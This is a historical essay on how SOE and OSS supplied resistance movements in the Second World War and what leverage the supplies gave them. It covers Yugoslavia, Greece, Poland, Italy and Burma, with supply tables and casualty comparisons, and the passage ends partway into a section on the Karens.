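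SOE and SIS were less hostile to each other than the most quotable remarks suggest. Malcolm Muggeridge, a journalist who had served in SIS, wrote that the two services were "more abhorrent to one another" than the Abwehr was to either. But SOE arranged parachute training for SIS, and SIS voluntarily gave up control of SOE's signals. In Burma in 1945 SOE ran successful operations with SIS's people, according to SOE in Burma (2020), a website about SOE's work there. Late in the war there was still friction in Spain over which service should track down hidden German assets, and a second file described by History Commons discusses putting both services there under one head.

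From September 1944 SOE, SIS and the two Dutch offices met daily in London as a standing committee, and Mackenzie found no serious friction among them after that. The Dutch movements they supplied were still quarrelling over who should command the resistance in the Netherlands.

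## Arms as political leverage over rival factions

Unlike the Dutch movements, which only quarrelled, rival resistance movements in Yugoslavia and Greece fought each other, so every container of supplies strengthened one side in a civil war. SOE also hoped that supplies would give it influence. In April 1943 it told the British chiefs of staff that it had sent too little to Draža Mihailović, the royalist leader in Yugoslavia, to gain "a controlling Allied influence" over him. A sponsor has this kind of leverage over a movement only if it can withhold something the movement cannot get elsewhere.

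### Where the supplies went

| Country | Allied deliveries by air (short tons) | From OSS's packing station in England, January–September 1944 (short tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | Over 18,150 | – |
| France | About 11,740 | 3,055 |
| Italy | Over 6,490 | – |
| Greece | About 2,700 | – |
| Albania | Over 1,320 | – |
| Netherlands | About 590 (from September 1944) | – |
| Poland | – | 119 |
| Belgium | – | 96 |
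| Norway | – | 56 |
| Denmark | – | 9 |

The figures for Yugoslavia, Italy and Albania come from *The Army Air Forces in World War II* and are in short (American) tons. The same work credits American aircraft with about 900 tons for Greece, roughly a third of the Allied total, so the total is about 2,700 tons. The French total is Foot's, converted to short tons. The Dutch figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying Mackenzie's count of 4,634 containers by the average container weight for France.

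The last column, from ARSOF History, covers a single packing station for nine months, so it cannot be compared with the first. It excludes the increase in flights to Norway and Denmark late in 1944 and six and a half tons that OSS had stockpiled in Sweden by mid-December, which Norwegian officials had carried in as diplomatic mail.

Distance explains some of the differences. Until the Allies captured airfields in southern Italy in the autumn of 1943, only four-engined bombers could carry a useful load from North Africa to most of Yugoslavia. The RAF wanted those bombers for attacking Germany and hunting U-boats. Dakota transports could make the supply flights from Brindisi.

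Amsterdam is much closer to the English airfields than Limoges is, but the Netherlands received only about a twentieth of the supplies that France did. Aircraft based in Italy supplied both the Italian partisans and the Yugoslavs, yet the Italians got about a third as much. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes this to strategy. Regular armies already held a front across Italy, and France and Yugoslavia took priority in the summer of 1944.

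### Poland as the test for distance

The Polish case suggests that political favour did not decide who got arms. The Poles had a government in London, and *The Polish Country Section of the Special Operations Executive 1940-1946* (Bines, 2008) calls their resistance the largest and most efficient in occupied Europe. But the RAF dropped disappointingly little to them, according to Harrison's *The British Special Operations Executive and Poland* (2001).

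Distance limited how much aircraft could deliver to the Warsaw rising. On 1 August 1944 the Home Army, the main Polish underground force, rose against the Germans as the Red Army approached. British planners calculated that the fighters in the city needed 90 containers a day, or 15 Halifax loads of six containers each. A Halifax could hold 15 containers, but presumably fuel took up too much of the weight. Over one four-day period crews flew 26 sorties and dropped seven loads over the city. At six containers a load, that makes 42 containers, when the Poles needed 360.

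Over the two months of the rising, RAF, Polish and South African units lost 39 aircraft in 172 sorties, a loss rate of nearly 23 per cent. The American Carpetbaggers lost 25 bombers in 2,857 attempted sorties to western and northern Europe, a rate of under 1 per cent.

Politics lengthened the supply flights. Zaremba (1947) writes in *The Warsaw Commune* that using Soviet airfields would have halved the distance, but Moscow refused. The Soviets relented only when the fighting was almost over. On 18 September, 110 American bombers dropped about 1,250 containers and flew on to Soviet territory, but the defenders recovered only about 250. ARSOF History gives 1,084 containers for this drop. At 220 pounds each, they would account for all 119 tons in the table, so OSS's packing station may have supplied Poland only once in those nine months.

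London had also decided against a large effort. The chiefs of staff gave the Polish resistance a secondary role, sabotage, and said they could not save a rising from defeat. Harrison finds that SOE did not make this clear enough to the Poles, and concludes that its contribution did more harm than good. Bines calls that verdict extremely harsh, because hardly anyone else helped the Poles, and they sent messages of thanks for what they received. He also argues the shortage of supplies was rarely SOE's fault. Even if he is right, SOE could have given the Poles a blunt warning without having more aircraft. A Polish courier flew in with advice on how little help to expect, but he arrived too late to change the commanders' minds.

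### Three conditions for leverage

Suppose the forty resisters of the invented market town now receive eight containers a month. If London stopped sending them, the resisters could replace two by raiding police posts, so they would lose six. They think there is an even chance that London would carry out its threat to stop supplies if they ambush the police. Disobeying would therefore lose them an average of three containers a month, and they will obey only if ambushing the police is worth less to them than that.

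In general, a movement gives way to its sponsor if it expects to lose more by refusing than by obeying. The expected loss from refusing is the value of the supplies it could not replace elsewhere, multiplied by the chance that the sponsor would really stop sending them. The sponsor therefore has leverage only if the movement needs the supplies, cannot fully replace them and believes the threat.

If the forty find a depot that could replace seven of the eight containers, their expected loss from disobeying is only half a container a month. If they have no depot, but London needs the railway cut so badly that there is only a one in ten chance it will stop supplying them, the expected loss is 0.6 of a container. A sponsor that sends almost nothing has little to withhold, though it can still promise to send more.

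The Home Army badly needed arms and could hardly expect them from Stalin. But London could not have offered it a large supply in return for waiting, because the aircraft could not deliver that much. Bines reports that money for Poland was plentiful, but the Poles decided how to spend it.

### From Mihailović to Tito

Mihailović's Chetniks were mostly Serb royalists. Their rivals, the Partisans, followed the communist Josip Broz Tito. By the start of 1942 the first British officers to reach Yugoslavia had joined the Chetniks, whom the Yugoslav government in exile supported. By January 1943 SOE's Cairo office had growing evidence that Mihailović's men were doing little fighting, and signs that some were working with the Italians.

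SOE teams first reached the Partisans in April 1943. Captain Bill Deakin joined Tito's headquarters in May, followed in September by Brigadier Fitzroy Maclean, Churchill's personal envoy. Maclean's report of 6 November recommended supporting Tito alone. The chiefs of staff considered it in mid-November, and Mihailović received no supplies after that. A telegram in the US State Department's files sets out the British plan to withdraw the missions from his forces, stop sending "supplies and money", and urge King Peter to dismiss him. Most of the British officers with the Chetniks left early in 1944.

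| Period | Average tons a month | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 1943 | 45 | Chetniks and Partisans together |
| January–March 1944 | 84 | Partisans |
| April–September 1944 | 900–1,000 | Partisans |

In the second half of 1943 aircraft delivered only about 270 tons to Yugoslavia, under 2 per cent of what they delivered there during the whole war. Deliveries did not double in the first quarter after the switch, so the change of side cannot explain the later twentyfold increase. Bad weather kept aircraft on the ground, and the Allies had too few people in Yugoslavia to receive large drops. On 14 March 1944 headquarters in Italy asked Major Owen Reed, the liaison officer with the Partisans in Croatia, how many containers he could handle in one night. He had two radio operators, and replied that mass drops would have to wait until he had more staff. That increase came with better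 weather, Dakotas, more reception parties and daylight flights under fighter escort.

Historians disagree about what persuaded Churchill. Batty (2013), in *Hoodwinking Churchill*, is certain that it was Maclean's report. Cripps, in *Mihailović or Tito?*, emphasises decrypted German signals, especially those of the Abwehr, which earlier historians could not use. The dates partly support Cripps. Churchill was trying to get more supplies to the Partisans early in 1943, and on 22 June, before Maclean had gone to Yugoslavia, he wrote that SOE's request for more aircraft for the country had priority "even over the bombing of Germany".

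The Allies had military reasons to switch their support from the Chetniks to the Partisans, though Murray, in a thesis on the switch, calls it "inexplicable". The Partisans were more numerous and fought the Germans more. They also held country bordering Italy and Austria, where the Allies most wanted to tie down German troops, while the Chetniks were mainly in Serbia and Montenegro. Deakin, in *The Embattled Mountain*, an account of the first mission to Tito, also treats Chetnik collaboration as one influence on the final break with the Chetniks.

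Mihailović's defenders suspect that communists in British service slanted the reports. The Independent describes "concerted efforts" by SOE's Cairo office, whose staff included the communist James Klugmann. It also points to John Cairncross, later exposed as a Soviet agent, who worked with the Yugoslav section at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in 1943. Both men had the opportunity to slant reports, but that does not prove that they did so or that it changed the decision. Deakin and Maclean lived with the Partisans, who could choose what to show them but could not fabricate the Abwehr's signals. SOE's reports also sometimes favoured Mihailović. In April 1943 it told the chiefs of staff that he controlled about 100,000 troops and could have 250,000 if he received enough arms and British officers.

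Mihailović had good reason to believe that Britain might cut off his supplies, but he had little to lose, since the RAF flew only 25 supply sorties to the whole of Yugoslavia in the year to January 1943. He might also have expected more from a local truce with the Italians than from another supply flight. His caution had once suited London, which told SOE in May 1942 to "avoid premature large scale risings".

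By the summer of 1944 Tito needed the Allies much more, even though he had armed many of his men with weapons from the surrendering Italians. On 22 and 23 August aircraft evacuated 1,078 people, nearly all of them wounded Partisans, from a makeshift strip in Montenegro. The local commander, who now had fresh ammunition and no longer had to care for these wounded, then recovered most of the ground he had lost. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* argues that air supplies "made the difference between victory and defeat". That may be true of battles like this one, but the Partisans were already much stronger than the Chetniks before the large deliveries began.

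Britain still had little leverage over Tito. It had given up the only other large movement it could support, and it wanted German divisions tied down in Yugoslavia before the Normandy landings, so a threat to stop supplying him would not have been convincing. Tito also had Soviet support. In February 1944 American aircraft towed in gliders carrying 23 Soviet officers. On 3 June, after a German attack on his headquarters, a Soviet transport flew Tito to Bari. The British had planned to tell him that the King ordered him to work with the Chetniks against the Germans, but he went on fighting the Chetniks and took power after the war.

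### EDES, ELAS and the Italian weapons

SOE used a large share of its aircraft to supply Greece. In April 1943 it planned to use six of its ten Mediterranean Halifaxes for Greece and the other four for Mihailović. Some of the supplies went to the communist-led ELAS, but SOE increasingly backed its smaller rival EDES, whose leader, Napoleon Zervas, was a republican and an anti-communist.

In July 1943 ELAS agreed to cooperate with EDES and other bands under the British command in the Middle East. After Italy surrendered in September, ELAS seized the weapons of Italian troops in Greece, and in October it attacked EDES. The British stopped supplying ELAS, but this could not end the fighting because ELAS now had the Italian weapons. ELAS may have planned to destroy EDES all along, so the weapons may not have caused the attack.

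Zervas depended on the British far more than ELAS did. He had about a quarter as many men and no comparable stock of captured arms, so a threat to cut off his supplies would have been serious. But the British had little reason to threaten him, because he was keen to attack the Germans and already opposed the communists.

By October 1944 the communists controlled about 70 per cent of Greece, while EDES held a small enclave in Epirus. ELAS had mortars and mountain guns. In May, Churchill had proposed sending 5,000 British soldiers to forestall a communist takeover when the Germans left. In December the new Greek government ordered the resistance movements to disband, and ELAS tried to take Athens. British and Greek government troops drove it out by early January, with heavy RAF support.

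### Did London starve the French communists of arms?

Communist fighters in France complained that London was sending arms to everyone but them. They had some grounds for suspicion, because many had little besides pistols and most of London's money went to movements likely to side with de Gaulle.

Most non-Communist maquisards were short of guns too. On 13 June 1944 Eisenhower's headquarters received a conservative estimate that 16,000 maquisards had arms and another 31,800 were waiting for them. SOE's figure for armed resisters in May was far higher, but it included people in towns. If the June estimate was roughly right, two maquisards in three had no weapon. Communists who kept away from SOE's circuits also had no easy way to ask for a drop, so they would have received fewer containers even if London had been impartial.

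The mass drops of that summer are evidence against a policy of denying arms to communists. On 14 July American bombers dropped 3,780 containers on France, and about two-thirds of them (2,491) landed around Limoges and Brive. In the hills south-east of Limoges, the communist Georges Guingouin led one of the strongest maquis in France. The planners had chosen areas where the maquis were fighting hard and running out of supplies.

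The delivery tables do not record the politics of the people who collected the containers, so they cannot show whether politics affected who received arms. A fair test would compare communist bands with others that had equally good radio links. In any case, bands that received almost nothing had little reason to fear being cut off, and those that received guns could use them as they liked. One communist group near Compiègne also collected a load meant for Team Alfred's partisans.

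### How movements pushed back

Leverage worked best on a small group that needed something soon and had only one source for it. It was stronger before a drop than after. Once a container had landed, London could withhold only ammunition and spares, and the effect of withholding ammunition depended on the gun. A Bren needed .303 rounds, which usually had to come from Britain, but a Sten fired the same 9-millimetre rounds as many German weapons. Italian partisan leaders later accepted written terms from the Allies in return for support, but they were dealing with an Allied army in Italy as well as a distant sponsor.

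A movement that wanted more supplies could exaggerate its numbers, which London could not easily check without officers on the spot. SOE had little incentive to correct the figures because it needed them to get aircraft. SOE also exaggerated its own claims. After the Allied conference at Teheran in late 1943, it claimed that the chiefs of staff had told it to deliver 680 tons a month to the Balkans. It later had to admit that it had calculated this figure from a directive, using a method nobody recorded.

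Hoarding also weakened the sponsor's hold, because a band with six months' ammunition could ignore a threat to cut off supplies for most of that time. The accusation that ELAS avoided the Germans and saved its weapons for a civil war comes largely from its opponents, and ELAS men had helped to blow up the Gorgopotamos viaduct in 1942. London could not easily object to hoarding, because it often wanted resisters to hide their arms until an Allied landing, and a group doing so looked much like one preparing to fight its rivals.

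A second sponsor was a faction's best protection against losing the first, provided it had supplies to send. After the British stopped supporting Mihailović, the Americans still needed his help to rescue airmen who had come down in Chetnik territory. On the night of 9 August 1944 four American transports landed south of Belgrade and began an evacuation that brought out 268 people, 226 of them Allied airmen. By October 356 airmen had got out through Chetnik territory, but the Allies did not resume supplying Mihailović.

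## Italian partisans and Alexander's proclamation of November 1944

Mihailović lost his supplies because the British had chosen to back Tito, and in 1944 partisans in northern Italy were short of supplies partly because Tito's deliveries took priority. Then, on 13 November, Sir Harold Alexander, who commanded the Allied armies in Italy, told them by radio to stop large operations for the winter. Italy is therefore close to a test of what happens to a movement when its sponsor reduces support, but an imperfect one, because supplies had been short for months before the broadcast and increased soon after it.

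### The summer of 1944

Italy's government surrendered to the Allies in September 1943 and its army fell apart. The Germans occupied the country as far south as Naples and put Mussolini at the head of a fascist republic. Several anti-fascist parties had their own partisan bands, the largest being the communist-led Garibaldi brigades. A Committee of National Liberation for Northern Italy, based in Milan, tried to lead them all. Rough estimates usually put the partisans' strength at about 80,000 in the summer of 1944, perhaps half that in midwinter, about 80,000 again in March 1945 and well over 100,000 by mid-April.

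Allied commanders encouraged this growth, up to a point. In May 1944 Alexander asked the partisans to step up their attacks but warned that it was too early for a mass rising, according to the Manawatu Times' *Alexander's Orders To Italian Patriots* (1944). After Rome fell in June, General Mark Clark of the US Fifth Army urged partisans farther north to do more. The Germans moved divisions from the rear to the front that summer, and partisans took over whole valleys and proclaimed small republics, including one around Domodossola, near the Swiss border. They had to defend this territory without artillery. *Working with the enemy* (Cacciatore, 2019), a thesis on the British and the Italian partisans, finds that the partisans' own high command had doubts about taking it over.

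The Allies attacked again on 26 August and by 21 September had broken through the Gothic Line, the German defences in the Apennines. But the offensive then stalled short of the Po Valley, which gave the Germans time to deal with the partisan republics.

### Requests for arms

British officers who lived with the partisans asked for supplies throughout the autumn. Squadron Leader Beckett, near Tolmezzo in the far north-east, began asking at the end of August. By 15 October he was complaining that 6,000 partisans in his area would have to disperse. Two days later he reported that the Germans had completely surrounded them.

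On Monte Grappa, north-west of Venice, Captain Brietsche persuaded partisans to hold the mountain because he trusted that weapons would come. Headquarters agreed to a drop too late. The Germans carried out mass executions and left the bodies of hanged partisans on display in Bassano. Near Modena, Captain Wilcockson reported that the local leaders had only three bullets left and were saving the last one for him. Major Johnson did receive some drops, but they were standard containers that included woollen underpants, although he had specified the calibres of ammunition he needed.

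In late summer the main problem was a lack of aircraft. London had cut Italy's share of supplies to send more to Yugoslavia. In December No. 1 Special Force, the SOE organisation that ran these missions, blamed the failure to supply them on the aircraft shortage of August and September. In October the weather was probably the bigger obstacle. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American squadron assigned to northern Italy could fly there on only seven nights that month. It attempted 85 sorties, completed 33 and lost two bombers. Beckett and others insisted the skies over their dropping grounds were perfect, but they could not see the clouds over the Apennines or the airfield at Brindisi, hundreds of miles to the south.

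On 22 October No. 1 Special Force warned that the Germans might soon overrun at least 11 missions in the north-east. It wanted an airfield closer to the missions by 15 November. Otherwise it might have to tell Alexander's headquarters that it could not keep the Italian resistance going, and try to withdraw the missions. A few days later Lord Selborne, SOE's minister, protested to Churchill. He wrote that he had called the Italians out on instructions and that it was not fair to let them "drop like a hot potato". He also complained that nobody had told him about the cut until the day before.

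By mid-October some partisan leaders were already turning recruits away because they could not arm, clothe or feed them. Their central command disapproved and told them to take weapons from the Germans.

### What Alexander said, and who heard it

In a proclamation broadcast on 13 November, Alexander told the partisans to save their ammunition and wait for orders. An MP who asked about it in the House of Commons summarised it as advice "to cease large-scale operations". He dated it to 12 November, while NS-Täter in Italien's *Autumn and Winter 1944/45*, a history of the German occupation, gives 10 November. The advice was sound, because partisans who tried to hold mountains and valleys with a few rounds each had suffered terribly that autumn, and smaller bands could at least escape.

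The way the advice was delivered was much worse than the advice itself. Alexander's headquarters seems to have hardly consulted SOE, whose missions had radios and could have passed it on in cipher. Instead it was broadcast openly, so the Germans and the fascists could hear that the Allies did not expect to reach the Po Valley before spring. The fascist republic was offering an amnesty to partisans who surrendered, and in some regions, according to NS-Täter in Italien, many gave up, at least for a time, because of the cold, the strength of the enemy and the promise of a pardon. No. 1 Special Force complained that the lack of supplies had also given the enemy a powerful theme for propaganda.

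Many partisans took the message to mean that the Allies were abandoning them. Men wanted by the police could not go home and wait for spring. The partisans' command agreed to move some bands down from the mountains to the plains, but refused to suspend guerrilla warfare. Hansard (1944) records that the War Secretary, Sir James Grigg, would not give the reasons for the broadcast, saying only that a wish to abandon the partisans "to the tender mercies of the Germans" was not one of them.

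Alexander's broadcast cannot have caused the partisans' earlier defeats. The Germans had retaken Monte Grappa by early October, and they attacked around Udine and in the Ossola valley that month. In late December they attacked around Piacenza, where two partisan divisions had armed some 7,000 men. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes this attack as a response to a marked increase in partisan activity, so these partisans had been doing the opposite of what Alexander advised. The Germans scattered them and reopened the roads for a while, but the bands were soon reassembling near La Spezia.

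The broadcast probably did the most damage by lowering morale, which helped persuade tired men to accept the amnesty. It may also have encouraged the Germans to send more troops against the partisans, but the Germans could see without it that the Allied offensive had stopped.

### Supplies after the broadcast

The American air force's figures cover particular units rather than every flight, but they are good enough to show the trend.

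| Period | American units counted | Short tons dropped in Italy | Tons a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–30 September 1944 | One bomber squadron | About 74 | 100 |
| October 1944 | The same squadron | About 54 | 50 |
| 22 November 1944–9 January 1945 | One transport group | Over 494 | 300 |
| 11 January–7 May 1945 | One transport group and two bomber squadrons | About 3,060 | 780 |

(The September and October tonnages are estimates, based on the squadron's average load of 1.6 tons in its first 36 sorties.)

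The transport group in the third row flew its first mission on 22 November, nine days after the broadcast. The table excludes RAF drops, which made up most of the earlier deliveries, so the real increase was less steep. But the Italian partisans received 6,490 short tons by air over the whole campaign, and American aircraft dropped 68 per cent of it, very little of that before November. Nearly two-thirds of the total must therefore have arrived after Alexander told the partisans to stop large operations.

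Many winter flights still achieved little. Between 11 and 20 December one squadron flew 38 sorties to a single dropping ground north of La Spezia and delivered only 16 tons. In January another squadron flew 24 sorties, and the crews did not see the correct signals on half of them. The Allies also distributed supplies unevenly. Cacciatore finds that from the end of 1944 SOE favoured bands in the north-east, which lay on the Germans' line of retreat, over those in the north-west. Where the Allies had less interest and dropped less, partisans were still dispersing and lying low in February.

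### The agreement in Rome

On 7 December, less than a month after the broadcast, delegates of the northern committee signed an agreement with the Allied command in Rome. The Allies promised up to 160 million lire a month. At the official rate of 400 lire to the pound, this was £400,000, or about £5 a month for each of 80,000 partisans. The total was a little over half of what RF section had sent to France each month before the liberation.

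In return, the committee agreed to follow the Allied commander's orders. General Raffaele Cadorna, a regular officer whom the Allies trusted, would command the partisans, with Ferruccio Parri of the left-wing Action Party and the communist Luigi Longo as his deputies. As the Germans withdrew, the partisans would keep order and protect factories and power stations. They would then hand over control to the Allied military government, and disband and give up their weapons if it told them to. The Allies accepted the committee as the leader of the resistance in the north, but not as a government. The SS arrested Parri soon after he returned to Milan, and OSS negotiated his release.

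The subsidy gave the Allies more control over the partisans than in the summer. In August Major Mott-Radclyffe, a British officer, had warned that the bands were collecting fairly large sums from sources he could not trace. He feared that political parties would later claim to have financed them and end up with something like private armies. The agreement made the committee, rather than each party, the channel for Allied funds, though it did not stop parties from raising money.

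### Did the Allies want the movement to fail?

Italian writers have long accused the British of denying the partisans supplies because so many were communists. They can point to real suspicion in London. The Foreign Office blamed SOE for arming the Greek communists, and Mott-Radclyffe did not want SOE to do the same in Italy. After the Germans retook Domodossola, partisans complained that the Allies had refused them heavy weapons for political reasons. Alfredo Pizzoni, who chaired the northern committee, asked an SOE officer about it and did not believe his answer, which was that the supplies had been ready but bad weather had grounded the aircraft.

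The aircraft went instead to Yugoslavia, where Tito's Partisans were also communists and much closer to taking power. This is the biggest difficulty for the theory that Britain cut supplies to Italy out of fear of communism. On 9 September the Foreign Office, citing political reasons, asked whether Italy could have a larger share at Yugoslavia's expense. The British minister at Allied headquarters replied that there were too few aircraft. Selborne also had a political argument for more supplies, since he feared that OSS would win influence over the Italian partisans if SOE had nothing to give them.

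British officers in the field did not describe a movement close to revolution. They estimated that only 15 to 20 per cent of the men in the Garibaldi brigades were communists. Others had joined because a brigade was near their homes or had a good fighting record. One officer who attended a lecture on Marxism by a brigade's political commissar doubted that the commissar understood the subject.

Cacciatore concludes that the Allies had no coherent policy towards the partisans. The way the Allies disarmed them supports this. In the autumn of 1944 a hasty disarmament at Cervia, on the Adriatic coast, demoralised bands around Ravenna that were still helping the Allies. Yet many British units ignored the rules and kept armed partisans as guides and patrols because the partisans saved Allied lives. Cacciatore relies heavily on British files, and an official who wanted to weaken the communists might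 not have said so on paper. But the same files contain furious telegrams from liaison officers, which show that if there was a plot, the officers who were supposed to carry it out had not been told.

The Allies did want to limit the partisan movement, as a milder form of the accusation holds. In May 1945 No. 1 Special Force reported that Allied commanders had never aimed to form a secret army in occupied Italy. They wanted small bands that would harass the Germans and hand in their guns afterwards, whereas many partisans wanted to free territory and govern it. The terms of the Rome agreement included most of what the Allies wanted. From late November, however, the Allies were also arming the partisans faster than ever before.

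### Spring 1945

The German front collapsed in April 1945, and partisans captured so much equipment that many no longer needed airdrops. Isolated groups in the Alps still did, and some were asking for supplies even after the Germans in Italy surrendered on 2 May. According to the CIA's *The OSS and Italian Partisans in World War II*, partisans liberated every major northern city before Allied combat units arrived, largely thanks to parachuted arms and their own intelligence networks. The article is by an OSS veteran, who might be expected to rate the airdrops highly. The Allied armies had also just broken the German defences, and if they hadn't, the cities could have been retaken, as Domodossola was.

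Cadorna then ordered the partisans to hand in their weapons by 7 June, the Allies' deadline (Auckland Star, *MUST HAND IN ARMS*, 1945). The Allies' propaganda branch had predicted in November that the partisans would surrender few of their arms and that the parties would keep the rest.

The Italian movement did not depend on the Allies for its existence. It shrank that winter, but it survived an autumn of scarce supplies and a public request to stand down, and was fighting hard around Piacenza within six weeks. This evidence would be stronger if the Allies had really cut the movement off, but the winter drops and the subsidy helped many bands last until spring. The partisans depended on the Allies much more for timing, though this had little to do with radio signals. Alexander could not stop them with a broadcast, but they could hold towns and valleys only while his armies kept the Germans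 busy. This is why the republics of the summer fell and the cities the partisans took in April stayed free.

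## Guerrillas in Burma and Malaya

Japan overran the British colonies of Burma and Malaya between December 1941 and May 1942. Communist guerrillas in Malaya had no radio link to the Allies for three years and received nothing by air until 1945, yet their army grew to thousands of men. In northern Burma, OSS built a guerrilla army of about 10,000 almost from nothing, and flew in much of its food as well as its guns.

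### Detachment 101 and the Kachins

OSS's Detachment 101 arrived in India in the summer of 1942 with 21 men, none of whom had seen combat. General Joseph Stilwell, the American commander in the region, told its leader, Carl Eifler, that he wanted to hear "booms coming out of the jungle", and Eifler thought he had ninety days to produce them. SOE helped him a good deal. Colin Mackenzie, who headed SOE in India (not the William Mackenzie who wrote its history), let the Americans recruit as long as SOE had first choice of recruits. He also lent them a liaison officer who knew men from Burma's mines and timber firms.

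The historian Troy Sacquety, in *The Failures of Detachment 101*, counts only one success among the six parties that the detachment sent deep into Burma in 1943. In February A Group parachuted in to blow up three railway bridges south of Myitkyina, a town with a Japanese air base. It destroyed one bridge and lost one man, and the rest walked out. On 24 February B Group jumped farther south, in daylight. William Peers, who later commanded the detachment, watched from the aircraft as villagers converged on the group. The Japanese captured and killed all six men. In March the six men of W Group landed by boat on the west coast and vanished.

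Only A Group had worked among the Kachins, a people of the northern hills. The groups also differed in preparation, since B Group had jumped without any reconnaissance and W Group had never practised landing from boats. But A Group's parachute training had lasted only a few hours, so friendly villagers were probably its main advantage. The Kachins had suffered badly from the Japanese and disliked the Burmans who collaborated with them. They also knew Americans, because American missionaries had lived in the hills for decades and created a written form of the Kachin language.

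The detachment did much better when it sent small parties in on foot. They set out from Fort Hertz, an outpost in the far north that the Allies still held, walked a short way into Japanese-held territory and settled among the Kachins. Peers, in *Intelligence Operations of OSS Detachment 101*, counts six bases behind the lines by the end of 1943. Each base recruited a few Kachins to guard it, lay small ambushes and gather information. Runners brought the information in, and an operator radioed it to India.

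The Americans could not find a portable radio that would reach India from Burma, 200 to 500 miles away, so they designed and built their own. Most of the Kachins they trained as operators could manage 25 to 45 words a minute, at least twice the usual speed of an operator in France. An agent who parachuted in also carried a pigeon in a bamboo cage. Once he had tested his radio, he released the bird with a message that all was well, or with instructions for dropping another set.

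### Aircraft in return for targets

In the winter of 1943–44 Stilwell's Chinese and American troops began to advance towards Myitkyina, and he needed guides and information. He ordered OSS Detachment 101 to expand to about 3,000 guerrillas and gave it the weapons, people and aircraft it needed. He would approve 10,000 if the guerrillas proved useful.

The air force that carried supplies to the guerrillas in Burma benefited directly from their help in finding targets, whereas Bomber Command got little from the maquis in return for its aircraft. In the Hukawng Valley, where thick jungle hid the Japanese supply depots, an agent would choose a bridge or a prominent tree that a pilot could recognise, then radio the distance and bearing from there to the depot. Pilots hit many targets that they never saw. The Japanese guessed that Kachins were guiding the bombers and started to shoot Kachins on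 sight, so the detachment had to suspend these reports for a time. By Peers's account, the detachment eventually chose 90 to 95 per cent of the US Tenth Air Force's targets.

Sacquety (2008), in *Wings Over Burma*, gives figures for the air supply, converted here to British tons.

| Date | Guerrillas | Dropped by air |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1942 | A few recruits around Fort Hertz | – |
| November to mid-December 1943 | Small groups at six bases | 37 tons in all |
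| June 1944 | About 3,300 | – |
| October 1944 | Approaching 10,000 | Over 446 tons a month |
| March 1945 | About 10,000 | 659 tons |
| May to July 1945 | About 3,000 | – |

The drops in March 1945 amounted to nearly a third of the monthly rate for all of France in the summer of 1944, and ten C-47 transports carried most of them. The transports could fly by day because the Japanese no longer had enough fighters to stop them. In January 1944, Japanese fighters had shot down three of the detachment's supply aircraft in one day, killing 23 men. Crews parachuted ammunition and radios but pushed out rice in double sacks without parachutes, and a falling sack could kill anyone who tried to catch it.

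The 659 tons come to about 148 pounds for each guerrilla. Food made up 69 per cent of the reserve in the detachment's warehouses that month. If the drops had the same mix, each guerrilla received about 3.3 pounds of food a day, enough to live on. The maquis, by contrast, mostly ate what they could buy or take locally. The warehouses also held silver rupees and opium, which the detachment used to pay its guerrillas.

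Small groups could manage without supply drops for a while. Lieutenant Daniel Mudrinich, an American officer with the Kachins, recalled waiting as long as a month between drops during the monsoon, by which time the rice was mouldy. One group of 80 men captured elephants and bullocks for transport and raided Japanese depots for food. But 10,000 people could hardly have lived that way in thinly populated hills, especially while helping an army advance.

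Kachin scouts led American troops to the Myitkyina airfield in May 1944 without the Japanese noticing. One scout, too weak from a snakebite to walk, guided the column on horseback. The Japanese held the town until August. Meanwhile, Mudrinich and 200 guerrillas spent nearly two months beside the Irrawaddy, shooting at Japanese who tried to escape on camouflaged rafts. Sacquety (2008), in *A Special Forces Model*, believes that Detachment 101 tipped the balance in northern Burma. That is hard to test, because more than 30,000 Allied troops were besieging about 5,000 Japanese at the time. Still, it is impressive that only some 90 Americans and British were in the field with the guerrillas.

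Many Kachins would have opposed the Japanese even without OSS. India Burma Soldiers' *The Burma Campaign* (2022) describes a British-led force of Kachin Levies that also supported the advance on Myitkyina. Many of Mudrinich's Kachin officers and sergeants had served before the war in the Burma Rifles, a colonial regiment. But OSS recruited, armed, paid and largely fed the 10,000, who would not have existed as a force without it.

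The Kachin resistance also depended on the Americans for direction. When the Allies took Lashio and Mandalay in the spring of 1945, Detachment 101 received orders to disband. After Chinese and American troops left for China, the detachment had to re-form about 3,000 guerrillas, with Kachins at their core, to seize a Japanese escape road to Thailand. The road was in the Shan States, far south of the Kachin hills, and Kachins who had only wanted the Japanese out of their own country could have gone home by then.

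### Counting the dead

Sacquety credits Detachment 101 with killing at least 5,500 Japanese while losing about 200 Americans and local people. Armchair General, a military history magazine, gives nearly the same figures. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wreaking Havoc Behind Enemy Lines* (1998) gives a similar figure for Japanese dead but far higher losses among the guerrillas.

| Source | Period | Japanese killed | Detachment's own dead |
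|---|---|---|---|
| Sacquety | Whole war | At least 5,500 | About 200 |
| Armchair General | Whole war | 5,447 | 202 |
| The Christian Science Monitor | Whole war | 5,400 | 365 |
| Peers | Last three months | Over 1,200 | Over 300 |

Peers commanded the detachment. If his figure for the last three months is right, the guerrillas must have lost more than 200 people in the whole war. The total could have been 365, as the newspaper reported, but then they lost at most 65 people in all the earlier fighting while killing about 4,200 Japanese, a ratio of 65 to one. In the last three months, against Japanese troops who stood and fought, the ratio was four to one.

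Ambushes can be very one-sided, especially against soldiers on a raft. Mudrinich's Kachins usually fired everything they had for five or ten minutes, then scattered before the Japanese could react, so they had little chance to count bodies. One group counted a Japanese soldier as dead if somebody saw his body or saw him fall after being shot. Some of those who fell must have been wounded or taking cover, and two guerrillas might have reported the same man. But the count left out anyone who crawled away and died.

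The detachment had learned to distrust other numbers from the field. Kachin agents regularly reported three times as many Japanese as there were and, after training to correct this, a third of the true number. Their estimates became reliable only in the winter of 1944–45. Nobody could check their claims about the number of dead against the bodies, though the errors in their other estimates do not prove that they tripled that number too.

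### The Karens and Operation Character

SOE's Far East branch, later known as Force 136, found many of its recruits among the Karens, who live in the hills of eastern Burma. When the British army retreated in 1942, Major Hugh Seagrim stayed behind with the Karens and trained irregulars. According to Trenchfighter, an amateur history site, nobody in India knew in 1943 whether he was still alive. That February SOE launched Operation Harlington to find him.

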